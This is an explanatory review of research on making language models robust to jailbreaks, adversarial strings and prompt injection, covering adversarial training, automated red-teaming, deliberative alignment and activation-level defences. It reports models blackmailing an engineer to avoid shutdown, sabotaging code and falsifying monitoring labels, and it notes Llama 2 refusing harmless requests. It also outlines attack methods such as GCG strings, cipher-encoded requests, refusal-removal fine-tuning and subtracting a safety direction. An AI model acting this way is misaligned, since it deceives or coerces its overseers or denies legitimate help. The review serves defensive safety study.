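- whether a film review from the website IMDB is positive
- which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful
- which of two chatbot conversations is more harmless
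- whether two passwords match
- which of two words is longer

In a seventh task, the chat versions of Qwen2.5 received harmful questions and could write whatever they liked in reply.

All three attacks added a short piece of meaningless text. RandomToken tried random strings until one worked. GCG used full access to the model to calculate which token replacements would push it furthest towards a wrong answer, and improved the string over many rounds. BEAST built a string one token at a time, keeping the most promising versions, and did not need access to the model's internals. An attack on a classifier succeeded if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

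Size alone was an unreliable defence. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% against the largest, but on spam it worked better against a model of 6.7 billion parameters than against one of 124 million. Size made no difference to robustness on the word-length task. With Qwen2.5, size seemed to help on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam.

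The larger chat models were consistently harder to break with harmful questions, but they had already gone through safety training, so the test measured the combined effect of size and training.

Adversarial training was far more reliable. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model on 200 examples and added the attacked examples to a pool. They trained the model on 1,000 examples, some from the pool and some clean, and made the attack stronger for the next round. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean inputs usually stayed the same or improved, whereas adversarially trained image classifiers had lost several points of accuracy.

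Adversarial training took little computing power compared with pretraining. Before it, an attack using 0.0001% of the pretraining compute succeeded against Pythia on the spam task about half the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of the pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach the same robustness, but they needed more computing power in total because each example took more to process.

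The researchers then tested the trained models against attacks not used in training. Training against GCG also protected models of all sizes against BEAST, a weaker attack with its string in the same place, at the end of the text. When the GCG string instead came nine-tenths of the way through, the larger models kept most of their robustness, while the smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the string came at the beginning, no size of model was reliably robust.

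A person would recognise the string as gibberish in any position, so moving it would make little difference to them. The trained models behaved more like the image classifiers that had learned to ignore blue patterns but not red ones. Training made larger models robust to a wider range of changes in the attack, but that robustness still failed once the attack had changed enough.

Training against a weak attack gave limited protection against a stronger one. Training against random strings reduced GCG's success rate on small models from over 95% to under 75%, but larger models gained much less. Because the classifiers chose a label without writing a chain of thought, these experiments concern general competence rather than explicit reasoning.

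### The price of attack and defence

The same study asked who gains when both sides spend more. Let D be the computing power that the developer spends on adversarial training and A the computing power that an attacker must spend on one input for a 2% chance of success. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the relation between them was close to a straight line, which means that

A = c · D^s

where s is the slope of the line and c sets its height. With a slope of 1, doubling D would also double A. The slope was below 1 for every size of model tested.

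If the slope is 0.5, doubling the resources used for defence multiplies the resources needed for an attack by 2^0.5, or about 1.41. The developer has to use four times the resources to double what the attacker needs. If both sides double their resources, the attacker gains. The slope was even lower when the attacker used a method or position that was not in the training.

The researchers still think that defence may win in the long run, because the lines were higher for larger models. Suppose c is 1 for a small model and 20 for a large one, with a slope of 0.5 for both. If the developer uses 100 units on adversarial training, an attack takes 10 units on the small model and 200 on the large one. Attacking the large model therefore takes more than defending it, until the defence budget reaches 400 units. If c keeps rising with model size, the defender will keep this advantage at larger and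 larger budgets.

This is an extrapolation from models with at most 12 billion parameters, and the attacker had the advantage against all of them. The calculation also omits that adversarial training is done once and protects every user, while the attacker must spend again on each input, so defence could be practical even if the slope is unfavourable. But A doesn't include the effort of inventing a new kind of attack. Placing the string at the beginning took little ingenuity, and it made much of the money spent on defence worthless.

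### When one model attacks another

Attackers become more capable too. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. They had language models attack each other in more than 600 attacker-target pairs, with 29 different targets.

In each test, an attacker model received a harmful request and one of four published attack methods, which included persuasion, role play and gradual escalation over several turns. It wrote a prompt, read the target's reply and the reply's score, and tried again. The researchers allowed up to 25 attempts at each of 50 requests and used the best result from the four methods. Safety-trained models tend to refuse to write jailbreaks, so the researchers first removed the refusals from 22 attacker models by fine-tuning them on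 about 1,500 harmful examples.

The measure of ability was the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score. Scores on the social-science parts of the exam predicted success better than scores on the science and engineering parts, perhaps because knowledge of psychology and persuasion helps in writing a jailbreak. Targets with higher scores were harder to break, and success dropped quickly once a target's score exceeded the best attacker's, which was about 62%.

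To combine the two effects, Panfilov and colleagues turned each score p into logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The capability gap is the attacker's value minus the target's:

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

They then fitted a straight line between the gap and the attack success rate S:

logit(S) = k · δ + b

Converted back to percentages, the line becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The median values across targets were k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. With these values, the formula gives a success rate of 31% when there is no gap, 72% when the attacker is one unit ahead, and 7% when the target is one unit ahead. The curve for the Qwen2.5 models also predicted results fairly well for closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI, which the researchers had not used to fit it.

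The forecast for human red-teamers uses the same formula. Panfilov and colleagues assumed that a human attacker has an MMLU-Pro score of 89.8% that stays fixed while models improve. The human would then succeed on 64% of requests against a target scoring 80%, 31% against a target with the same score as the human, 11% against one scoring 95% and about 2% against one scoring 98%. On this view, people will eventually be unable to jailbreak the best models.

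An exam score describes a human attacker poorly, though. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that people reuse tricks that worked on earlier requests, and that four automated methods do not cover everything people try. The rates also cover only 25 attempts per request, while a determined group could make thousands.

Skill at attacking also doesn't have to come from general ability. The Go program that beat KataGo lost to amateurs, so judging by the capability gap, it should have had no chance. It won because it was trained specifically against KataGo. Panfilov and colleagues accept that similar training could let language models attack more successfully than their curve predicts, but note that attackers trained on one target have often transferred poorly to newer ones. OpenAI and Gray Swan have since built specialised attackers of this kind.

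### Separating ability from safety tuning

The forecast also assumes that a target becomes harder to jailbreak because it becomes more capable. The experiment provides much weaker evidence for this than for the corresponding claim about attackers. When attackers of different ability face the same target, the target's training stays the same, so differences in success must come from the attackers. But the forecast keeps the attacker fixed and improves the target. The evidence for that case comes from comparing targets that differ in both ability and safety training, so either could explain why some are harder to jailbreak.

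Capability and safety training tend to increase together, since companies that build more capable models usually also spend more on making them safe. Panfilov and colleagues gave all target models the same safety instructions but could not give them the same training. They wanted to measure the computing power used for safety training, but developers rarely disclose it. A target's exam score may therefore partly reflect how much safety work its developer did.

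Four early models from Meta support this suspicion. The three sizes of Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 were much harder to jailbreak than their scores predicted, even for far more capable attackers. Llama 2 is known for refusing even some harmless requests, and the Llama 3 model appears to have gone through adversarial training. Later Llama models returned to the general trend. If ability mattered most, they should not have lost this extra robustness.

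Panfilov and colleagues excluded the four models when they fitted the curve for target vulnerability, which explained 83% of the variation among the rest. The exclusion, which they disclose, is reasonable for describing most current models, but it removes the clearest cases of heavy safety training from a curve that seems to show robustness rising with ability. They conclude from the four models that intensive safety training can keep a system robust for longer as attackers improve.

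The Llama models are evidence that trained-in robustness can last against stronger attackers. All the attackers used the same four methods, so it may be less durable against new ones. It can also be fragile under further training, which the researchers used to remove their attackers' refusals.

In the experiments on Pythia and Qwen2.5, larger models without safety training were only sometimes more robust. With adversarial training, larger models learned from fewer examples and were more robust to a slightly changed attack. Capability may therefore help mainly by making safety training more effective. This would explain the trend that Panfilov and colleagues found among models with broadly similar training. It would also explain why training can outweigh capability when models come from different developers, as in the 2026 prompt-injection competition, where capability was only weakly related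 to robustness.

### The kind of attack matters

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) examined whether AI safety tests measure anything other than general ability. If they do not, a company can present an ordinary improvement in ability as progress on safety, the practice its title refers to. The study combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 ability tests into a single capability score for each model, using the weighted average that best captures the differences between models. It then compared the models' ranking by this score with their ranking on each safety test.

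A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues scored every test so that a higher score means a safer model. They found the following correlations for robustness to attacks.

| Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Reasoning questions that people wrote to fool older models | 81.5% |
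| Language tasks with typos, paraphrases and similar changes | 65.5% |
| Language tasks with stronger word changes | 45.8% |
| Jailbreaks that users had written and shared | −31.4% |
| Jailbreaks that an attacker model had refined | −42.8% |
| Meaningless strings found with GCG | −28.4% |

More capable models did better on the first three tests, but this is weak evidence that they resist attackers better. Scores on the language tasks correlated with capability at 61.7% even without the typos and paraphrases, so those changes barely affected the ranking. Questions that fooled older models are also static attacks, and for a newer model they are simply hard questions.

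Capability brought no measurable benefit against jailbreaks. The negative correlations suggest that more capable models were somewhat less robust, but with only 26 models, a correlation weaker than about 39% in either direction can easily arise by chance, and only one of the three is stronger than that.

Image classifiers showed the same split. Performance on unaltered photos chosen for their difficulty had a 97.9% correlation with ordinary accuracy. Among 63 adversarially trained classifiers, robustness to the kind of pixel attack that Mądry and colleagues used had a −41.8% correlation with ordinary accuracy.

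The results of Panfilov and colleagues point in the opposite direction from those of Ren and colleagues. Panfilov and colleagues found a negative correlation between capability and successful attacks, while Ren and colleagues found one between capability and failed attacks. Panfilov and colleagues describe the two results as consistent because both correlations are negative.

Differences in the models and attacks could account for this. The 26 models included the four unusually robust Llama models that Panfilov and colleagues left out of their curve, but not the later reasoning models. Some were also very small, and a model too weak to give a useful harmful answer can look safe. Ren and colleagues took their jailbreaks from a standard collection made for other models, while Panfilov's attackers adapted to each target.

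The tests also measured different things. Wei and colleagues point out that older attacks are designed to make a model fail at a task, while jailbreaks are designed to make it succeed at a task it should refuse. Understanding a sentence despite its typos depends on ability, but ability does not determine whether a model refuses a harmful request. A more capable model can write a better refusal, but it can also write a better harmful answer.

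Ren and colleagues also gave models simple rules to follow, then had a user try to get them to break the rules, for example by misrepresenting what a rule meant. More capable models tended to follow the rules better in straightforward cases (a correlation of 41.6%), but this tendency was much weaker when the user was working against them (16.1%). All of the models answered without a chain of thought in which they could have checked the user's version of the rule against the original.

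## Training models to reason from rules and principles, from December 2024

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024) described how the company trains its o-series models to recall its safety rules and apply them in a chain of thought before answering. The chain of thought lets the models check whether a user has misstated a rule, which a model that answers immediately has little chance to do. The method combines trained-in robustness with robustness from general reasoning, since training supplies the rules and the model has to reason about how they apply.

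### Deliberative alignment step by step

Developers had long used written rules in safety training, but mostly to label answers as good or bad. Training gave the model only these labels, so it had to infer the rules from them. Deliberative alignment instead teaches the model the text of the rules.

OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then gives the model requests that raise safety questions, with the relevant part of the company's policy in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, then an answer. A second model, also given the policy, filters out poor examples. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompts and trains the first model to reproduce the remaining chains of thought and answers.

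Let x be the request, s the policy text, c the chain of thought and y the answer. The model produces the examples with the policy in view, from the distribution π(c, y | x, s). Training then minimises

−E[log π(c, y | x)]

where s no longer appears. To predict a chain of thought that cites a rule it cannot see, the model has to learn the rule. Ordinary refusal training includes only y, so a model can fit the examples by reacting to something superficial, such as an alarming word.

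The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes new chains of thought and answers, the judge scores them against the policy, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. People do not have to write or label answers, so the company can produce training data for a new rule once it has written the rule.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wrote a request in a simple letter-substitution cipher. The user asked how to take payments for an adult website without the police being able to trace them, and told the model not to print the decoded message. In its chain of thought, the o1 model decoded the request, noticed that the user was trying to trick it, compared the request with the policy on helping people break the law, and refused. GPT-4's safety training had often failed to cover encoded requests. o1 applied the policy in the same chain of thought in which it decoded the request,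 which is close to the safety-capability parity that Wei and colleagues had called for.

The rules do not have to mention ciphers for this to work. The same should apply to languages missing from the safety data, where ordinary refusal training can fail badly. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) tested small open-weight models on 572 translated harmful requests in each of 14 languages. In Yoruba, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of the requests and Qwen2.5 7B with 74.9%. If a reasoning model restates a Yoruba request in English in its chain of thought, its rules should apply as usual, provided it understands Yoruba well enough.

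OpenAI reports that deliberative alignment generalised strongly to safety scenarios outside its training data. It also found that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at both refusing jailbreaks and answering harmless requests that sound dangerous. Improving on both matters because a developer can always block more jailbreaks by making a model refuse more of everything. But the jailbreaks came from a static collection, and o1 differed from the other models in much more than its safety training.

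*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a later OpenAI study, has a cleaner design because it compares two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differ only in their safety training. However, it compares training a model to refuse with training it to give as much help as is safe, so it does not isolate the effect of reasoning about rules.

### Which parts of the training matter

Experiments on open-weight models have tested the components of this training separately. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) used reinforcement learning with several rewards, including one for safety reasoning and one for non-maliciousness. Removing the safety-reasoning reward made the model substantially less safe against both plain and adversarial harmful requests, and removing the non-maliciousness reward reduced safety even more. Training the reasoning therefore helped, but it could not replace the non-maliciousness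 reward.

*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that training on short chains of thought also made models much safer, and that about 1,000 safety examples were enough. Attack success rates were between 4.0% and 7.3% when the training data also included harmless examples to prevent needless refusals. This makes it less likely that deliberative alignment works only by letting the model reason for longer.

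Some unsafe behaviour remains after such training. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes it to the base model, the model before this training. Researchers at Anthropic gave a similar explanation for a different failure.

### Reasons compared with examples

In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which models from several companies worked as agents in fictional dilemmas. Some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The tests show how well safety training generalizes to situations it did not cover, but they do not measure resistance to jailbreaks, because no attacker asks for the blackmail.

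In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure mainly to gaps in that training. Nearly all of Claude 4's training against harmful behaviour consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. They believe that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, much of it from science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of the effect of its safety training depended on the name.

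The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios much like the tests, in which the assistant always declined to act unethically. This cut the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. The rate is an average over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

They then generated better answers to the same kind of scenario, using a system prompt that told the model to be open about its uncertainty and to respect legitimate rules. They removed these instructions before training, much as OpenAI removes its policy text. The new answers were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%.

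In a third dataset, the user faced the dilemma instead of the AI. Users asked for advice about problems they could solve by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and the assistant gave a thoughtful answer. This data was much less like the test, but a small amount of it worked as well as the largest set of test-like scenarios.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
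|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, with ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million | About 3% |
| Larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

To make the advice data, Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant section of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19%. They conclude that teaching the reasons for good behaviour works better than showing examples of it. That is plausible, but rewriting may also have improved the advice in other ways, and the experiment does not fully separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of better answers. The reasons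 were part of the answers the user would read, and none of this data included extended thinking.

The differences between the models were clearer in situations unlike the test. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test, its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. Among the experimental models, the one trained on advice did best overall in a broader automated audit. Training directly on the test can therefore hide a problem without solving it. Similarly, the defences against image attacks looked strong until someone tried a different attack.

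Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well, in which the narrator can explain why a character makes a choice. None of this material was specifically about blackmail, but a large set of documents and stories cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%. Documents worked better for teaching the constitution's contents than the same information in chat form.

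Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who show that some training data generalises much better than other data, not that most of it generalises well. Some of their results also support Lindsey's view. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and the gap remained even in Opus 4.5.

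In July 2026, Anthropic published four case studies of new failures, in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used for monitoring AI, and coached whistleblowers. A score of zero on the original 2025 blackmail tests therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will behave well in other situations.

### When reasoning weakens refusals

Deliberative alignment adds safety training to a model that can already reason. Without enough of that training, reasoning can make a model less safe. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three small open-weight models from the DeepSeek-R1 family with the chain of thought on and off, and found that the models were much safer with it off. In the main tests without a defence, the models failed to refuse between 54% and 64% of 250 jailbreak prompts.

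The parameters were the same in both settings, so the models had not lost the ability to refuse, but writing a chain of thought somehow overrode it. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) cites earlier evidence that reasoning models can recognise a request as harmful and then gradually reason their way to the conclusion that it is harmless. For example, a model might decide that someone asking how to break into a car has probably locked themselves out.

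OpenAI had found that its own models often resisted attacks better when they reasoned for longer. One likely reason is that OpenAI had taught them what to look for. A model that has mostly learned to reason by solving problems may treat a harmful request as another problem to solve.

Training agents only to complete tasks can have a similar result. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) compares training mixes for agents that operate a computer. An agent trained only on examples of completing tasks avoided 6.7% of attacks. An agent trained for the same number of steps on a mix that included safety examples avoided 66.3%. The two agents completed almost the same share of ordinary tasks (49.0% and 49.7%).

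This difference of about 60 percentage points is between two kinds of training, not between the same agent before and after task training, so it does not measure how much refusal behaviour the task training destroyed. Most of the benefit depended on explicit refusals. When the training mix included examples of handling risks but no refusals, the agent avoided only 13.0% of attacks. *Beyond Task Completion* explains that training on completed tasks never shows an agent when to stop. Plain examples of refusing may therefore be necessary even if, as Kutasov and colleagues found, they do not generalise far on their own.

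### Deciding before the chain of thought

If a model's judgement gets worse once it starts writing, it could decide whether to refuse before it writes. Chen and colleagues built PreSafe to do this. They take a safe model, such as a reasoning model with its chain of thought switched off, and record which requests it refuses. They then train a small text classifier on these decisions, which can quickly estimate the probability of refusal for many more requests.

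Next, they train the reasoning model to make the same decisions. The model reads a request, and a temporary extra layer turns the model's internal representation of it, z, into a refusal probability:

p = σ(w · z + b)

Here w and b are the layer's parameters, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If the classifier's probability is p′, training minimises

L_task − λ [p′ ln p + (1 − p′) ln(1 − p)]

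L_task comes from ordinary training on examples of refusing harmful requests immediately and answering harmless ones with a chain of thought. The second term is small when p is close to p′, and λ sets its weight. For example, if the classifier gives a 95% probability of refusal, the penalty before weighting is 0.69 when p is 50% and 0.22 when p is 90%. Training changes the whole model as well as the temporary layer, so the model itself learns to represent harmful requests differently. The layer is then no longer needed, so the finished model takes no extra computing power to run.

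Chen and colleagues trained six open-weight reasoning models on about 5,000 harmful requests in many attack styles and 3,000 harmless ones. The attack success rate fell from 44–69% to at most 3.7% for jailbreaks that an attacker model had refined, and from 26–53% to at most 6.1% for meaningless strings found with GCG. The models did about as well as before on reasoning tests.

These were static attacks developed on other models, so the figures are little guide to how PreSafe would hold up against an attacker who studies it. The same experiments show how misleading such tests can be. R2D, an earlier defence, trains models on examples of safe reasoning. On the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it cut the success rate of the refined jailbreaks from 59.3% to 8.6% and that of GCG from 48.5% to 1.0%. But on another jailbreak collection, WildJailbreak, the rate was 65.0% with R2D and 64.4% without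 it, so safety training that includes reasoning can evidently be as narrow as any other kind.

### Making a disguised request look like a plain one

Shah and colleagues tested activation consistency training (ACT), another method that does not depend on the chain of thought. ACT pairs a plain harmful request with the same request disguised by a jailbreak. A safety-trained model usually refuses the plain version, so ACT trains the model to have the same internal state after reading the disguised version as it has after reading the plain one.

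A model's internal state consists of activations, the numbers it calculates at each layer for each token. Let h₀ be the activations of the original model and h those of the model in training. ACT minimises

E Σ_ℓ Σ_t ‖h(disguised)[ℓ, t] − h₀(plain)[ℓ, t]‖²

where ℓ runs over the layers and t over the last tokens that the two prompts have in common. There are typically about six of these, marking the end of the user's message and the start of the model's turn. The model does not learn a list of suspicious features or a model answer. It learns that the disguise should make no difference.

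For comparison, the researchers used the same pairs for bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which trains the model to answer the disguised request with the original model's full response to the plain one, including the chain of thought. Both methods used about 100 pairs and 100 harmless instructions per model.

Shah and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model. The attacker had 40 attempts at each harmful request, split into eight sessions of five, and could read the target's earlier replies within a session. The table shows the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded.

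| Model | No defence | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 88% | 57% | 33% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 15% | 0% |

The adaptive test exposed a weakness that static jailbreaks mostly missed in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. Without either defence, static jailbreaks succeeded against it 12% of the time, the lowest rate of the five models, but the trained attacker succeeded on 94% of the requests.

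The researchers also checked whether the defences relied on the chain of thought. They replaced each defended model's reasoning with a chain of thought in which the undefended model had decided to comply, then let the defended model write the answer. The ACT versions of all five models still refused at least 98% of the time, but most of the BCT versions lost their robustness and complied.

In a harder version of the test, the ACT version of Qwen3-8B could continue the compliant reasoning itself. It did so for an average of 342 tokens before changing course, and it refused 95% of the time. When Shah and colleagues also supplied the first sentence of a compliant answer, it refused all 82 requests. BCT had taught the models to pair safe answers with safe reasoning, so they stopped giving safe answers when the reasoning changed. ACT seems to have fixed the decision before the reasoning began.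 Users of a commercial model usually cannot replace its chain of thought, but they can try to influence it.

ACT was much less effective against prompt injection. On Qwen3-8B, static injections succeeded between 0.7% and 2.7% of the time on three benchmarks, but an adaptive attacker with eight attempts succeeded 59.3% of the time. The adaptive attacker's lowest success rate on any of the five models was 37.0%, and Gemma was almost unprotected. This may be because the adaptive test injected a harmless instruction, which told the model to begin its answer with a particular word. Unlike the request in a jailbreak, this is not something the model would refuse if asked plainly.

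The jailbreak defence also made the models somewhat less capable. Their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by 3 to 8 points with ACT and by at most about 2 points with BCT.

### What survives further training

Shah and colleagues say it is unclear how ACT would hold up if someone fine-tuned the model for another task. Their analysis gives some reason for concern, because in Qwen3-8B, ACT shifted the activations in roughly one direction. Adding that shift to the original model made it refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the defended model made it comply with most of them. Anyone with the parameters of an open-weight model could subtract the shift without any training. Adding and subtracting the shift also worked in the smaller Qwen model, but only partly in the other three models.

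Kutasov and colleagues did test further training. They applied reinforcement learning to four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had been trained on documents about the constitution. The benefit of the documents persisted, and alignment improved further. But the reinforcement learning used tasks that reward harmless behaviour, so the experiment does not show what long training on programming or mathematics would do.

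OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result. Researchers trained a model the size of o4-mini on documents about AI behaviour, then imitated the rest of the company's usual training. The documents improved the model's behaviour in chats, but on tests of agents it was indistinguishable from a model that had not seen them. In both settings, additional reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents.

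Documents about misaligned AIs improved behaviour in chats about as much as documents about aligned ones. If the model had been learning principles from the documents, the two sets should have had different effects. OpenAI used a public dataset, while Anthropic wrote its documents around the principles it wanted Claude to follow, which may explain their different results. Neither experiment shows how well such training would survive months of work on a model's other abilities. In August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its tests of alignment methods devised by AI agents also did not check whether the gains lasted through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

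Another approach is to put the reasons into pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) measured attack success after fine-tuning on harmless data, a direct test of durability. Training only on the safest texts made the models easier to attack than training on everything, probably because they had never encountered unsafe material. Rewriting risky texts in an educational style and adding refusals both helped, and robustness improved most when the data also included moral education. This agrees with Kutasov and colleagues, who found that adding explanations to examples of good behaviour helps, and here the benefit survived at least one round of ordinary fine-tuning.

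Trained-in robustness and robustness from reasoning are therefore largely compatible. The DeepSeek models could reason but had not learned well enough when reasoning should end in a refusal. R2D trained models to reason about safety, but they still failed on an unfamiliar set of jailbreaks. The content of the training seems to matter more than whether it involves reasoning. ACT and BCT used the same prompts, but ACT held up much better because it taught the models to ignore the disguise rather than to reproduce a particular response. Among the methods that teach explicit reasons, the evidence for deliberative alignment comes mainly from static jailbreaks, and the evidence for the ethical-advice training comes from dilemmas with no attacker. It is still unknown how well either would hold up against an attacker who adapts to it.

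## Longer reasoning as a defence, from January 2025

A developer can let a finished reasoning model reason for longer without training it again. OpenAI tested this as a defence in January 2025 on o1-preview and o1-mini, two of its first reasoning models. The researchers did not train either model against the attacks or give it information about the kind of attack. They only varied the inference-time compute by asking for more or less reasoning effort. The approach is attractive because the setting does not have to be adapted to each attack, and more reasoning also tends to improve a model's ordinary work.

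The o1 models had already learned OpenAI's safety rules through deliberative alignment. To separate the effect of reasoning from that of this training, the researchers mostly used harmless made-up rules, which left no doubt about what counted as a violation.

### Arithmetic, web pages and published jailbreaks

In the simplest tests, the model had to solve an addition, a multiplication or a harder maths problem. The prompt also contained a marked-off passage and told the model to ignore everything in it. The attacker could write anything there and had one of three goals: to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. For 35 + 48, these target answers would be 42, 84 and 581.

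One attack, like the many-shot jailbreaks of Anil and colleagues, filled the passage with examples of the wrong behaviour. It succeeded more often with more examples, but for any fixed number of examples, the success rate tended to zero as the model reasoned for longer. Another attack used a language model that read about its earlier failures and tried again, up to 25 times. Longer reasoning also helped against this adaptive attacker.

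The attack success rate sometimes rose before it fell. With very little reasoning, a model sometimes failed to carry out the attacker's instruction, particularly when it had to multiply the answer by seven. More reasoning first made the model able to follow the instruction, and then led it to notice that it shouldn't.

The web-page test was closer to real prompt injection. The model received a factual question and a page that contained both the answer and instructions to output a particular word instead. With enough reasoning, the attack's success rate fell to zero in most settings. In a version with several pages, it also approached zero, and raising the number of injections from 1 to 256 did not help the attacker much. However, the researchers strengthened this attack only by adding more injections. An attacker who rewrote the injection after each failure would have been a harder test.

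The researchers also combined 60 harmful requests with 35 published jailbreaks. For each request, they averaged the safety scores of the worst 10% of answers, to simulate an attacker who already knew which jailbreaks worked best on that request. The scores improved almost steadily with more reasoning. The attacks were static, but the improvement is notable because Ren and colleagues had found that greater general capability did not help against jailbreaks.

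### Forty people against five levels of reasoning

Forty red-teamers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They tried to get sexual, extremist, illicit or self-harm content until they had 20 successful prompts at each level. The researchers then tried each successful prompt at the other four levels, which gave 80 transferred attacks per level.

| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
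|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Transferred attacks that succeeded | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The number of attempts needed roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest, with no clear gain between levels 2 and 4. Transferred attacks did about equally well at the top three levels.

The 80 transferred attacks were also different at each reasoning level. Those tried at the lowest level had all beaten a model that reasoned for longer, while those tried at the highest level had only beaten models that reasoned for less. Weaker attacks may therefore explain some of the fall from 36% to 19%. This problem does not affect the count of attempts.

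Doubling the attacker's work is useful, but the success rate is still far from zero. If every attempt is equally likely to succeed, an average of 22.6 attempts per success means each attempt has a 4.4% chance. An attacker who makes 100 attempts then has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Where longer reasoning did not help

When the automated attacker could reword harmful requests freely, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. It usually began by removing signs of bad intent. For example, someone who wants help with plagiarism can ask how people used to get away with it, and a general answer may be acceptable even though it gives a cheat some help. OpenAI attributes the result to a grader that was stricter than the model's policy. That may be right, but it also means longer reasoning cannot settle a case the policy leaves open.

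A different attack used full access to the model. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers before processing it, and the attacker replaced some of these lists with artificial ones optimised to produce the wrong answer. Users of a hosted model cannot do this, so the test mainly measures how much a very strong attacker could achieve. Longer reasoning helped on nearly all the tasks, but with enough artificial lists the attack still often worked, even at the highest levels of reasoning tested.

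One transcript shows that a model can reason correctly and still give the attacker's answer. The model solved an algebra problem, noted that it had to ignore the marked-off text, and restated its correct solution of 259, but then gave 42 as its final answer. The attacker had optimised the artificial token to produce an ordinary chain of thought followed by 42, so the attack did not depend on an error in the reasoning.

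Attackers can also try to make a model reason less, which made attacks more effective, especially on o1-mini. A monitor could flag unusually short reasoning, but at every effort setting except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases. Some of those chains of thought were unproductive loops. Asking for more effort still helps on average, but a long chain of thought does not mean that the model has handled a particular attack well.

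### Open models with the rule in the prompt

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025), Wu, Xiang and colleagues repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They set the length of the chain of thought directly, with limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. If a model reached its limit, they ended its reasoning and asked for the final answer. If it stopped early, they added a word that prompted it to continue.

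The prompt injection test had 500 tasks, each with an unrelated instruction hidden in the data. For example, a model might have to explain a law using a text that ended with a question about what books are made of. QwQ-32B, a model from the Qwen family, ignored about 35% of these instructions with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. In a second test, users tried to extract a secret password from the model's instructions, and QwQ-32B's resistance rose from around 60% to 80% with more reasoning.

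The prompts included rules for how the models should behave. In the injection test, the rule was to follow instructions only from the task description and never from the data. Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to these rules, since longer reasoning gave the models more chance to notice and apply them. The result is good evidence that reasoning helps a model follow a rule in its prompt. But the hidden instructions were harmless and static, and the experiment does not show that a model would arrive at the rule by itself.

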